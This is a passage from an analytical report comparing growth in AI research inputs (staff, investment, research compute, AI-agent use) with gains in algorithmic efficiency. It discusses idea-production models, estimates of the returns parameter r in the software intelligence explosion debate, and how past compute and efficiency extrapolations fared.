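Press reports support the OpenAI figure. The Information reported 770 employees in late 2023, and dearhueman's *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gives about 4,500 in March 2026. Headcount therefore grew 2.1-fold a year. The company planned to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026. Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees during 2023, a 3.5-fold rise that was well above its average rate.

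These series are too short and irregular to show whether growth was exponential. The sources also disagree, with market research firms often reporting more employees than the press does. For its *AI companies* database, Epoch AI looks for figures on full-time, permanent staff, which leave out contractors, including many of the experts who write training data.

Growth at a few companies also differs from growth in the field. When a researcher leaves Google or a university for Anthropic, Anthropic's headcount rises but the number of AI researchers worldwide stays the same. Part of the twofold growth therefore comes from researchers changing employers, though this can still increase research if the new employer provides more computing.

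Headcounts also include people who do no research. According to Epoch AI, sales-related jobs grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions within a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Job advertisements are a rough guide, since one listing can lead to ten hires or none. But if each company's workforce had the same mix as its advertisements, Anthropic's 2.4-fold growth in a year would be only 2-fold outside sales, and OpenAI's 2-fold growth about 1.8-fold. Some of the remaining employees build products or run the business, so research staff may have grown even more slowly.

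### Money raised

Private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, according to figures that Hernandez and Brown cite. That is growth of 34% a year. US government spending on AI contracts grew at a similar pace, from about $150 million to $728 million.

By 2025, private investment had reached $344.7 billion according to Stanford HAI, which implies growth of 36% a year since 2018. The two sources may define investment slightly differently, but their growth rates are nearly identical, so the trend looks like a steady exponential.

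The years in between show otherwise. Private investment fell from about $145 billion in 2021 to $104 billion in 2023, then more than tripled in two years. Total corporate investment, which also includes mergers, minority stakes and public offerings, was just as uneven:

| Period | Corporate investment in AI | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2019 | $15 billion to $103 billion | 39% |
| 2019 to 2021 | $103 billion to $361 billion | 87% |
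| 2021 to 2023 | $361 billion to $201 billion | −25% |
| 2023 to 2025 | $201 billion to $582 billion | 70% |

Private investment grew by an average of 36% a year over the 12 years, but growth has not been close to that rate in any period since 2019. A few large deals now dominate the totals. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round alone was 12% of private investment in 2025. The private figures exclude state funding, such as the estimated $184 billion that Chinese government funds invested in AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

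Investment is a poor measure of research effort in any particular year, because companies can keep the money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a summary of Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Mergers, which make up much of total corporate investment, change who owns a company without necessarily paying for new research.

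Spending on buildings and chips is also an imperfect measure of the computing available to researchers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were expected to make nearly $700 billion in AI-related capital investments in 2026. Much of the resulting capacity will serve customers rather than researchers, and some of it will not be available for years.

Revenue has become another large source of funding. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. It grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of 7.5-fold. This is faster than exponential growth because the growth rate kept rising.

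### Money spent on research

Research budgets are more relevant than money raised, but few are public. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). About $19 billion of the spending went on research and development, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社 (2026, *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元*). For comparison, private investors put $7 billion into AI startups worldwide in 2012.

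The $19 billion figure for OpenAI's research spending comes from audited accounts, so it is one of the most reliable available. But it covers one company in one year, so it gives no growth rate, and it combines pay, computing and everything else that OpenAI classes as research. Anthropic's published figures are even less detailed, and Epoch AI could not separate the company's staff costs from its other expenses.

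### The largest training runs

Training compute has grown faster than any measure of researchers or funding. For the largest models, it has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts.

Growth in training compute seems to have slowed after the first few years and then continued at four- to fivefold a year. The 300,000-fold rise between 2012 and 2018 that Hernandez and Brown used averages about eightfold a year. The million-fold rise in large training runs over the nine years of the 2024 language study averages 4.6-fold, and estimates for notable models of all kinds are a little over fourfold. A steady exponential describes the later period reasonably well but the whole period since 2012 poorly, because six more years at the original rate would have multiplied training compute by another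 300,000.

Recent figures are less certain because the leading companies no longer publish the size of their models or training data. According to Stanford HAI, Epoch AI compiles the estimates from chip specifications and usage where it can, and otherwise may infer a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. Estimates inferred from scores are acceptable for a rough list of large models but useless for measuring efficiency. If a model scores well because its training was efficient, this method will overestimate its compute and hide the efficiency gain.

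A trend fitted to the largest training runs is a poor guide to a typical run. Most Claude models from 2026, for example, were trained with modest amounts of compute. A company can greatly increase its computing budget without using it all to train one larger model.

The world's stock of AI chips has grown more slowly than the largest training runs. Stanford HAI estimates that the stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives 2.6-fold for the year to late 2026. The two figures may be based on different measures of capacity, so the apparent slowdown may not be real.

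Most of that stock isn't available for frontier research. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres into about 1.7 million H100s, roughly a tenth of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among research, products and cloud customers.

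### Computing for experiments

Researchers find improvements mainly by testing ideas in smaller training runs before a company starts a large one. The amount of compute used for these experiments is probably the most relevant input to efficiency gains, but no company reports it separately. The closest substitute is spending on research computing, which also includes final training runs.

The AI Index gives this figure for OpenAI and Anthropic, along with the cost of inference, which means running finished models for users:

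| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research computing | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | 2.1× |
| OpenAI, inference | $1.8 billion | $8.0 billion | 4.4× |
| Anthropic, research computing | $1.5 billion | $4.1 billion | 2.7× |

OpenAI's total computing bill grew 2.8-fold while its research computing bill only doubled, so research fell from 69% of the total to 51%. The cause was the high expense of serving users. Total computing bills therefore overstate the growth in research computing, at least for OpenAI. This caveat applies to the longest recent series, in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, which tracks total computing costs. Those costs grew about threefold a year at OpenAI and about fourfold a year at Anthropic, where they rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

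Dollar figures also understate growth in the number of operations, because computation keeps getting cheaper. According to a price index in the AI Index, a given amount of GPU computation cost about 1/500 as much in 2024 as in 2006, so a dollar bought about 1.4 times as much computation each year as the year before. If rented computing got cheaper at that rate, OpenAI's research compute grew about 2.9-fold in 2025 and Anthropic's about 3.8-fold.

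Two years of data can't show whether the growth was exponential. OpenAI expected it to slow down, projecting that its research computing costs would grow more slowly than linearly from 2025 to 2030, according to *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*. It has since expanded its plans and committed to spending about $50 billion on all computing in 2026, roughly three times the 2025 total.

OpenAI's research computing budget and its staff both about doubled in a year, so research computing spending per employee stayed at around $1.8 million. Because chips became cheaper, that money bought perhaps 1.4 times as many operations per employee. The increase per researcher may be larger if the company hired mostly for sales.

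### Research done by AI

Since 2025, AI agents have done a growing share of the work at the leading companies, so headcount increasingly understates research effort. The size of this effect is unclear. METR thought agents probably accounted for most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, while Google DeepMind reported a steady pace.

PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's production code was merged through Claude. Engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024.

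When engineers write eight times as much code, research output can rise by much less, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose an engineer used to spend half of each day writing code and can now write the same amount in an eighth of the time. If the other half of the work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, takes as long as before, the engineer's total output rises only 1.8-fold. It could rise more if AI also speeds up the other work, or less if some of the extra code isn't useful. The 80% figure also doesn't mean that AI did 80% of the work, since people may still have decided what to build and checked the result.

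OpenAI's use of AI agents has grown much faster. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the value of coding-agent use by the company's researchers, at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, it would grow 4,096-fold in a year. If it started at 1% of the researchers' pay, it would exceed their pay within seven months.

This measures cost rather than useful work. An agent that works overnight on a failed idea adds as much to the total as one that finds an improvement, and the growth may partly reflect people running more agents while paying less attention to each. The agents also need chips, and if companies already count those chips as research computing, adding AI labour to research computing would count them twice.

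Revenue per employee is an even less direct measure. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts it at about $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI in May 2026, higher than at any other large technology company, and suggests that AI may have made employees more productive. But revenue also rises when more customers want the product, so Anthropic's higher figure isn't evidence that its researchers get more from AI than OpenAI's do.

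None of these figures measures AI's share of research work. A company could measure it by giving similar research projects to teams with and without AI agents and comparing how long they take.

### How the growth rates compare

| Input | Period | Growth per year | Was it a steady exponential? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 2013 to 2024 | 1.09× | Roughly, but slower in 2024 | Stanford HAI |
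| AI patents | 2010 to 2024 | 1.3× | No, sharply slower in 2024 | Stanford HAI |
| Private investment | 2012 to 2025 | 1.35× | No, it fell after 2021 and then surged | Hernandez and Brown; Stanford HAI |
| Staff at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic | Recent years | 1.4×, 2× and 2.4× | Too few figures | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
| Research computing costs at OpenAI and Anthropic | 2024 to 2025 | 2.1× and 2.7× | Only two years | Stanford HAI |
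| World stock of AI chips | Since 2022 | 3.3× | Possibly slower in 2026 | Stanford HAI |
| Largest training runs | 2012 to 2018 | 8× | Only two endpoints | Hernandez and Brown |
| Largest training runs | Recent years | 5× | Fairly steady | Bengio and colleagues |
| Coding-agent use at OpenAI | Part of 2026 | Doubling every month | Too recent | Epoch AI |

Efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year in the image retraining tests up to 2019 and almost threefold a year in the language study up to 2023. Papers, patents and private investment grew more slowly than either rate, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew faster.

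Whether research inputs have grown faster than efficiency in recent years depends on which efficiency estimate is right, since estimates range from about threefold a year to tenfold and higher. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew more slowly than even the threefold estimate. Research compute, adjusted for cheaper chips, grew about as fast as that estimate or slightly faster, but much more slowly than the tenfold one. Growth in the largest training runs falls between the two. Only the use of AI agents has clearly grown faster than every plausible estimate of efficiency growth, and the data on it cover just a few months.

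## Why exponential gains may need exponential inputs

Efficiency and the resources used to improve it have grown together for years, so the trends alone can't show what would happen if those resources stopped growing. Economists have studied this problem in older fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found that keeping up with Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Chip density grew by about the same percentage each year, while the growth per researcher fell by 6.8% a year.

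### More researchers for the same growth

To count researchers, Bloom and colleagues divided the total research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the average income of college-educated men. This gives the number of people the money could have hired, whatever the companies bought with it.

The result depends on which spending is counted. Other industry-wide measures give increases of 8-fold to 26-fold. Intel's research effort alone rose 347-fold, because the company accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. Headcounts at OpenAI and Anthropic may also exaggerate growth in AI research, because both companies started small.

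Bloom and colleagues tested a common assumption in growth theory, that a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth. If it held for chips, 18 times as many researchers should have made density grow 18 times as fast. The assumption also failed for crop yields, where research productivity fell by about 5% a year, and for the whole US economy, where research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s without a lasting rise in growth.

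Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the study, objects that it is odd to treat exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, a chip is more than 30 million times as dense as the first one, so it is unsurprising that the next doubling takes more people. The objection is fair, and Bloom and colleagues partly concede it by suggesting that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is still the right question for anyone extending an exponential trend.

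### A model of research

Growth economists describe this pattern with a formula that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply to software:

(1/A)·dA/dt = θ·R^λ·A^(−β)

A is efficiency, R stands for research inputs, and the left side is the growth rate of A. The constant θ only sets the units. The other two constants describe how research works:

- λ measures how much extra researchers speed things up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work.
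- β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once efficiency has doubled. If β is 0, improvements never get harder to find, which is the assumption that Bloom and colleagues rejected.

Suppose research inputs grow exponentially at a rate g. Efficiency can grow at a constant rate only if the right side of the formula stays constant, which requires R^λ and A^β to grow equally fast. R^λ grows at λ·g, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

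growth rate of A = (λ/β)·g = r·g

The growth rate of efficiency moves towards this rate from above or below. If A grows faster than this, A^β grows faster than R^λ and the growth of A slows down. If A grows more slowly, the reverse happens and its growth speeds up. Steady exponential growth in inputs can therefore produce steady exponential growth in efficiency, even though each improvement is harder to find than the last.

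The ratio r is the number of times efficiency doubles when inputs double. For chips, density grew at about 35% a year and research effort at about 6.8%, so r was about 5. Each doubling of density raised the research effort needed for the next one by only about 14%, but over more than 20 doublings the effort needed grew by a factor of 18.

### If inputs stop growing

With frozen inputs, the formula has a simple solution. If A starts at 1 and its initial growth rate is g₀, then after t years

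A = (1 + β·g₀·t)^(1/β)

If λ = β = 1 and the starting pace is threefold a year, then g₀ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and efficiency rises by 1.10 units every year. After five years it has improved about 6.5-fold, whereas the exponential trend would give 3^5 = 243. At the linear pace, a 243-fold gain would take 220 years.

The same model can compare other paths for research inputs:

| Years | Inputs frozen | Inputs rise by their starting amount each year | Inputs double each year | Inputs triple each year |
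|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1× | 2.6× | 2.6× | 3× |
| 3 | 4.3× | 9.2× | 12× | 27× |
| 5 | 6.5× | 20× | 50× | 243× |

Only the last column continues the original trend. If inputs double each year, growth is still exponential in the long run, but it slows from threefold to twofold a year. The middle two columns are almost the same after one year, so a forecaster could easily miss a change from exponential to linear input growth until its effects had built up.

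If inputs freeze, the five-year gain depends on β, ranging from 14-fold when β is 0.5 to 3.5-fold when β is 2. Data from a period of steady growth determine only the ratio r. A field with λ = β = 0.5 and one with λ = β = 1 therefore look identical while inputs grow steadily, but diverge when inputs freeze.

### Do the inputs matter at all?

Erdil and colleagues found surprisingly weak support for the formula in the US data used by Bloom and colleagues. Research effort and productivity rose together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that nearly seventy years of data contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three unrelated observations would. Their best estimate of r was about 0.25, but they could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured research effort had no effect on growth.

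The wrong people may have been counted, or the data may not be able to separate the effect of research from the passage of time. Either explanation is more plausible than that research doesn't need researchers. The 2024 language study had much the same difficulty separating the effect of compute from that of the date.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a small counterexample to falling research productivity. By METR's rough estimate, the work behind a 1% improvement stayed the same while the record time halved. If λ = β = 1, that work should have doubled. But a single halving is weak evidence, and the true β could easily have been well above zero.

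### Estimates of r

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. For the Stockfish chess program, they used 255 measurements of efficiency and the number of tests run each day on the project's testing platform. For the other four, they had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the people who had published on the subject.

| Field | Period | Efficiency growth | r | 90% interval | Ratio of growth rates |
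|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2012 to 2022 | Doubling every 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (training experience needed) | 2015 to 2019 | Doubling every 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 1997 to 2018 | Doubling every 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 4.2 |
| Linear programming | 1998 to 2018 | Doubling every 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.5 |
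| Stockfish | 2013 to 2024 | 55% a year | 0.8 | Standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |

The last column divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of inputs, which gives r only if growth has already settled at its steady rate. Stockfish apparently hadn't reached that rate. Its inputs grew at 23% a year, so with r at 0.825, its efficiency growth should eventually slow to about 19% a year. Efficiency was still growing at 55% a year, so the simple ratio is based on a temporary growth rate and overstates r.

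Stockfish has the best data in the table and the lowest r, but its standard error is too large to conclude that r is below 1. The estimate could also be biased, because volunteers may run more tests when the program looks ready to improve. The other four estimates are far weaker, because Erdil and colleagues started with a range of possible values of r, from 0.03 to 37.5, and narrowed it using only one average growth rate per field. That isn't enough data to test whether the formula fits, so the intervals are valid only if the formula and the chosen inputs are right.

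The estimate of r for image recognition depends heavily on how inputs are counted. The ratio of 1.45 implies that the number of authors working on both computer vision and deep learning grew about 1.9-fold a year. Deep learning was new, so this narrow count started from a low base. AI papers of all kinds grew by only 8.8% a year over a similar period. Using that figure would raise r from 1.4 to about 11, and neither count is clearly the right one.

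Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses these estimates to guess r for AI software as a whole. They also mention an unpublished preliminary analysis by Epoch AI in which r was at least as high for language models as for image recognition. For algorithms in general, they compare a median efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of about 4.

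They then adjust their estimate of r upwards, because measures of training efficiency miss entirely new abilities and some improvements in how people use and run models. Correcting for each omission might raise r by up to a factor of two. They guess that r is between about 1 and 4. The adjustments are judgements, but adjusting upwards is reasonable if the aim is to measure everything that better software contributes.

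### From threefold to tenfold

Most of this work assumed that language models become about threefold more efficient a year, the rate from the 2024 language study. Anson Ho of Epoch AI now thinks that tenfold is closer, and that the change should raise estimates of r several-fold. The effect is smaller than that, because r compares logarithms. If research inputs double every year, a threefold efficiency gain gives

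r = ln 3 / ln 2 ≈ 1.6

and a tenfold gain gives

r = ln 10 / ln 2 ≈ 3.3

so r roughly doubles. Ho's full range of 2-fold to 50-fold a year gives values of r from 1 to 5.6.

The measure of inputs matters about as much as the efficiency rate. The growth rates in this table come from staff numbers and from research computing budgets adjusted for cheaper chips:

| Measure of research inputs | Growth per year | r at 3× a year | r at 10× a year |
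|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at DeepMind | 1.4× | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Staff at OpenAI | 2× | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Research compute at OpenAI | 2.9× | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Research compute at Anthropic | 3.8× | 0.8 | 1.7 |

These simple ratios have the same weakness as the Stockfish one. If efficiency gains have recently sped up, as Ho suspects, they haven't settled at a steady rate and the ratios could be badly wrong. The efficiency rates also describe the whole field, while the inputs are for single companies, which benefit from research done elsewhere.

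### When AI does the research

So far, inputs have grown because companies hired people and bought chips. If AI systems could do all the research themselves, better efficiency would raise the inputs directly. On a fixed stock of chips, a company that halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher can run twice as many. R is then proportional to A, and the formula becomes

(1/A)·dA/dt = θ·A^(λ−β)

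If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each gain in efficiency makes the next one come faster. If r is below 1, growth slows. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially at a steady rate without new hardware or staff. Runaway progress on fixed hardware is often called a software intelligence explosion.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the two outcomes with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, which one researcher writes in two months, and the same chips can then run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the second doubling takes only three papers, and the number required keeps growing by half each time, the first four doublings take 2,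 1.5, 1.1 and 0.8 months, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total.

Software can't become infinitely efficient, so r would have to fall as software approached its physical limits. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect the first AI systems that can do research to be close to those limits.

Progress could continue for some time even if r is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last: 30 days, then 41, 55, 74 and 100. Efficiency would improve 32-fold in ten months, more than many estimates of the current yearly gain. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and under the formula efficiency becomes infinite in less than three months.

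Most estimates of r also come from training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers depends on the cost of running them, which may fall at a different rate from the cost of training. Developers can use better training methods to make each AI researcher more capable instead of running more of them, but nobody has measured how much extra research that would produce.

### Compute for experiments

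AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If the number of researchers doubles while the number of chips stays the same, each has half as much computing power for experiments, so total research inputs may grow much less than twofold.

Suppose research inputs are proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. If compute is fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises inputs by only 41%, and the value r must exceed for runaway growth rises to 2. This threshold is above the r of 1.6 calculated from threefold efficiency gains but below the 3.3 calculated from tenfold gains.

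Runaway growth is less likely if researchers can't replace compute beyond some point. Inputs then reach a ceiling however many AI researchers the company runs, and efficiency follows something like the frozen path in the earlier table. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes easy substitution between compute and labour one of two necessary conditions for an explosion. Adding chips makes runaway growth more likely. In one economic model that Erdil and colleagues analyse, growth also pays for more machines, so runaway growth can begin with r below 1.

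Eth and Davidson give several reasons to think compute wouldn't be a hard limit. Better training methods reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given quality, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could also choose experiments more carefully, find bugs before starting and stop failed runs early. Small experiments can also partly predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

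However, Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good at small scale but not at large scale. Ho adds that learning from human feedback and training on reasoning would probably have done little for a model like GPT-2. If the most important ideas can only be tested in a nearly full-size training run, making small experiments cheaper won't help much.

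Eth and Davidson guess that r is between 1 and 4, but they lower that range to about 0.5 to 2 for the case where hardware is fixed. They also note that past researchers could pick the easiest improvements at each new scale of computing, which wouldn't be possible if the scale stopped growing. The lower range includes values well above and well below the threshold, so we can't tell from it whether growth would accelerate.

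Large training runs could also cause delays, because some take months and a new model can't help with research until it is finished. A company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the next run could take a third of the time and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay runaway growth rather than prevent it. Their argument works only while efficiency grows fast enough to both shorten runs and improve models.

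The recent speed-up at Anthropic offers a little evidence on how far research labour can replace compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that progress roughly doubled in speed although training compute didn't start growing faster. This counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in compute. It doesn't test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that limited compute would cap progress at several times its current speed. Anthropic's compute also kept growing, so we can't tell from this case what would happen with a fixed stock of chips.

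### Growth that research didn't cause

Ho raises a separate problem with the estimates of r, in which efficiency gains are treated as the result of research effort. Scale-dependent innovations such as the Transformer can keep adding to the measured gain just because training runs grow. Dividing that gain by the growth in researchers makes each researcher look more productive than they were.

The correction could change the conclusion. If research inputs doubled every year, r would be about 1.7 using Forethought's doubling time of 7 months at the growing compute frontier, but about 0.9 using its doubling time of 13 months at fixed compute. Even 0.9 may be too high for the years since the Transformer was introduced, because the Transformer accounts for nearly all of the fixed-compute gain.

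Ho therefore thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before studying the question, despite his higher estimate of the efficiency rate. He still puts the chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in a year at about 15%. Better data might avoid the problem, since it may be useful without larger training runs.

Scale-dependence can also support the opposite conclusion. Forethought suggests that each increase in training compute may make a new set of improvements worth finding. If so, results from past small models are weak evidence of how many improvements remain at the much larger scales where AI systems might take over the research. A company that froze its compute at such a scale could have many more or far fewer improvements left to find than earlier researchers did.

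### Davidson's reply

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (26 November 2026), Davidson accepts that scale-dependence inflates r but argues that the effect is probably small. The size of the error depends on how often a company updates the older methods it uses for comparison.

Davidson illustrates this with invented figures in which mixture-of-experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A company that compared its newest model with one from before the invention would count the whole fourfold saving. If it instead compared each model with its immediate predecessor, it would count only the saving at the scale where it first adopted the method. In later comparisons, both models would use mixture-of-experts, so most of the further growth in its advantage would cancel out.

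Some error remains, because compute grows a little between one model and the next. Suppose a company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 operations and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the measured gain is about 3.3-fold. To estimate progress at fixed compute, the company should use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold. With inputs doubling every year, the correction lowers r from 1.7 to 1.3, which is still above 1.

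This is a good answer for efficiency rates that companies calculate from one model to the next. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from such calculations, but no company has confirmed it. The answer is less helpful for the public estimates, many of which compare models released years apart or fit one trend to a decade of results. It also leaves open the possibility that researchers found this year's improvements only because this year's larger budgets made them visible. Training the new methods at last year's scale corrects the size of each gain, but it can't show whether anyone would have discovered them at that scale.

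Davidson wants companies to publish the efficiency gain at both the new scale and the old one. That would measure the error directly and require only one extra training run per comparison, at the smaller scale. It is harder to test whether compute limits the discovery of new methods. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that existing estimates rest on weak data and poorly specified models, and that targeted experiments would help most. As one such experiment, Ho suggests restricting researchers' compute and seeing how much their progress slows.

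## How past extrapolations fared and what could end the trends

For language models, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a fixed result halves every eight months, with a range of about 2 to 22. The range of possible savings becomes enormous over several years:

| Halving time | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 months | 1.5× | 3× | 7× |
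| 8 months | 2.8× | 23× | 180× |
| 2 months | 64× | 260,000× | 1.1 billion× |

If computing prices stay the same, repeating a $100 million training run three years later would cost $32 million at the slow end, $4.4 million at the central rate and $380 at the fast end. Before rounding, the fast end is 1.7 months, which gives a three-year saving of 2.4 million-fold, nine times the figure in the table.

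The interval also describes only the average rate between 2012 and 2023, so a forecaster has to allow for a change in the rate as well. Later work has not narrowed the range much. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guessed at a gain of 2- to 50-fold a year, which compounds to between 8-fold and 125,000-fold over three years.

### The 2018 compute trend

OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, published in 2018, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, the total growth of 300,000-fold takes just over five years, about the time between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from October 2017. People often describe it as six years of growth, which would be eightfold a year.

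OpenAI argued that nobody should be confident the trend would stop soon and that it could last several more years, but did not predict a particular figure. Startups were designing chips for AI, and researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once. The hardware for the largest runs had cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI expected cost and physics to limit the trend eventually.

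The trend of tenfold yearly growth in training compute broke almost at once. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.4 × 10^23 operations, 300,000 times AlexNet's total. If compute had kept growing tenfold a year from there, a training run would have used nearly 4 × 10^28 operations by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of almost 2,000.

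OpenAI's own cost figures implied that the growth in compute would end early. If compute grows tenfold a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year, the hardware bill grows about sevenfold a year. At that rate, a bill of a few million dollars reaches $1 trillion in six or seven years.

Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that growth in the training compute of frontier models slowed around 2018 to about 4.2-fold a year. The slowdown could have begun anytime from late 2016 to mid-2019, so the trend may have ended before OpenAI published it. OpenAI's trend also ended with AlphaGo Zero, which made the extrapolation less accurate. AlphaGo Zero used most of its compute to play games that generated training data. Epoch AI excludes it and a sister program from its main fit because they distort the trend. Including both lowers the estimated growth since 2018 to 3.3-fold a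 year.

Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early researchers used much less compute than they could have. They caught up quickly, until training runs passed about 10^22 operations and needed large dedicated clusters.

A longer record would not have helped forecasters. OpenAI later added data back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. Anyone who had extended that trend from AlexNet would have expected sixfold growth by the time of AlphaGo Zero, but the actual growth was 300,000-fold.

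A steady rate has worked better since then. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, fourfold annual growth gives 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 4 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra, close to Epoch AI's estimates of 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. But Epoch AI chose that rate after seeing those models. The data available in mid-2020 gave rates from 3.2-fold to 6.9-fold a year, which would have put GPT-4 between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25. The estimate for GPT-4 falls inside that range, but the top of the range is about nine times the bottom after less than three years.

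Even a correct extrapolation would not have shown what the compute would achieve. Many people took the 2018 trend as a sign that extremely capable systems would arrive soon. Garfinkel replied in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that the data could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. If the achievements of those years needed a 300,000-fold rise in compute, and compute could not keep rising that fast, people should have expected progress to slow.

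### Cotra's assumption about software

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI, for the funder Open Philanthropy, missed in the other direction. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative system with 2020 methods, then assumed that this requirement would halve every two to three years, up to a maximum total gain. That was already slower than the 16-month halving time Hernandez and Brown had found for image classifiers.

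Cotra's assumption gives a 4- to 8-fold efficiency gain over the six years to 2026. Halving the compute needed every eight months gives a gain of about 500-fold, and a tenfold gain each year gives a million-fold. Even the longest halving time in the language study's range, 22 months, is slightly shorter than Cotra's shortest, two years.

Cotra's assumed rate was lower than nearly every later estimate, but the comparison is not quite fair because most of those estimates measure how fast the compute needed for an existing result falls. Cotra needed a rate for a system that nobody had built, and efficiency may improve more slowly for such a system.

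Both estimates were badly wrong, but their errors nearly cancel in a forecast of effective compute. The 2018 compute trend and Cotra's software assumption together imply growth of about 13-fold a year (10 × 1.3), while compute growth of 4.2-fold and efficiency gains of 2.8-fold give about 12-fold.

### How long older software trends lasted

Other kinds of software have improved for decades. The steadiest example is mixed-integer programming, which finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send on each route. Bixby, the chief executive of Gurobi, which sells software for solving these problems, timed successive commercial solvers on 1,892 practical problems using the same hardware. Hernandez and Brown plotted the results by release date and found that speed had doubled every 13 months for 21 years, a gain of around 700,000-fold. Moore's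 law gave about 1,500-fold over the same period.

Bixby had a commercial reason to show fast progress. But the tests stopped any search after 30,000 seconds, which made the oldest solvers look better than they were, so the true gain may have been larger. Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field that had improved faster, so this gain is the top of the range, not typical. Adding up the times for many different problems also smooths the trend.

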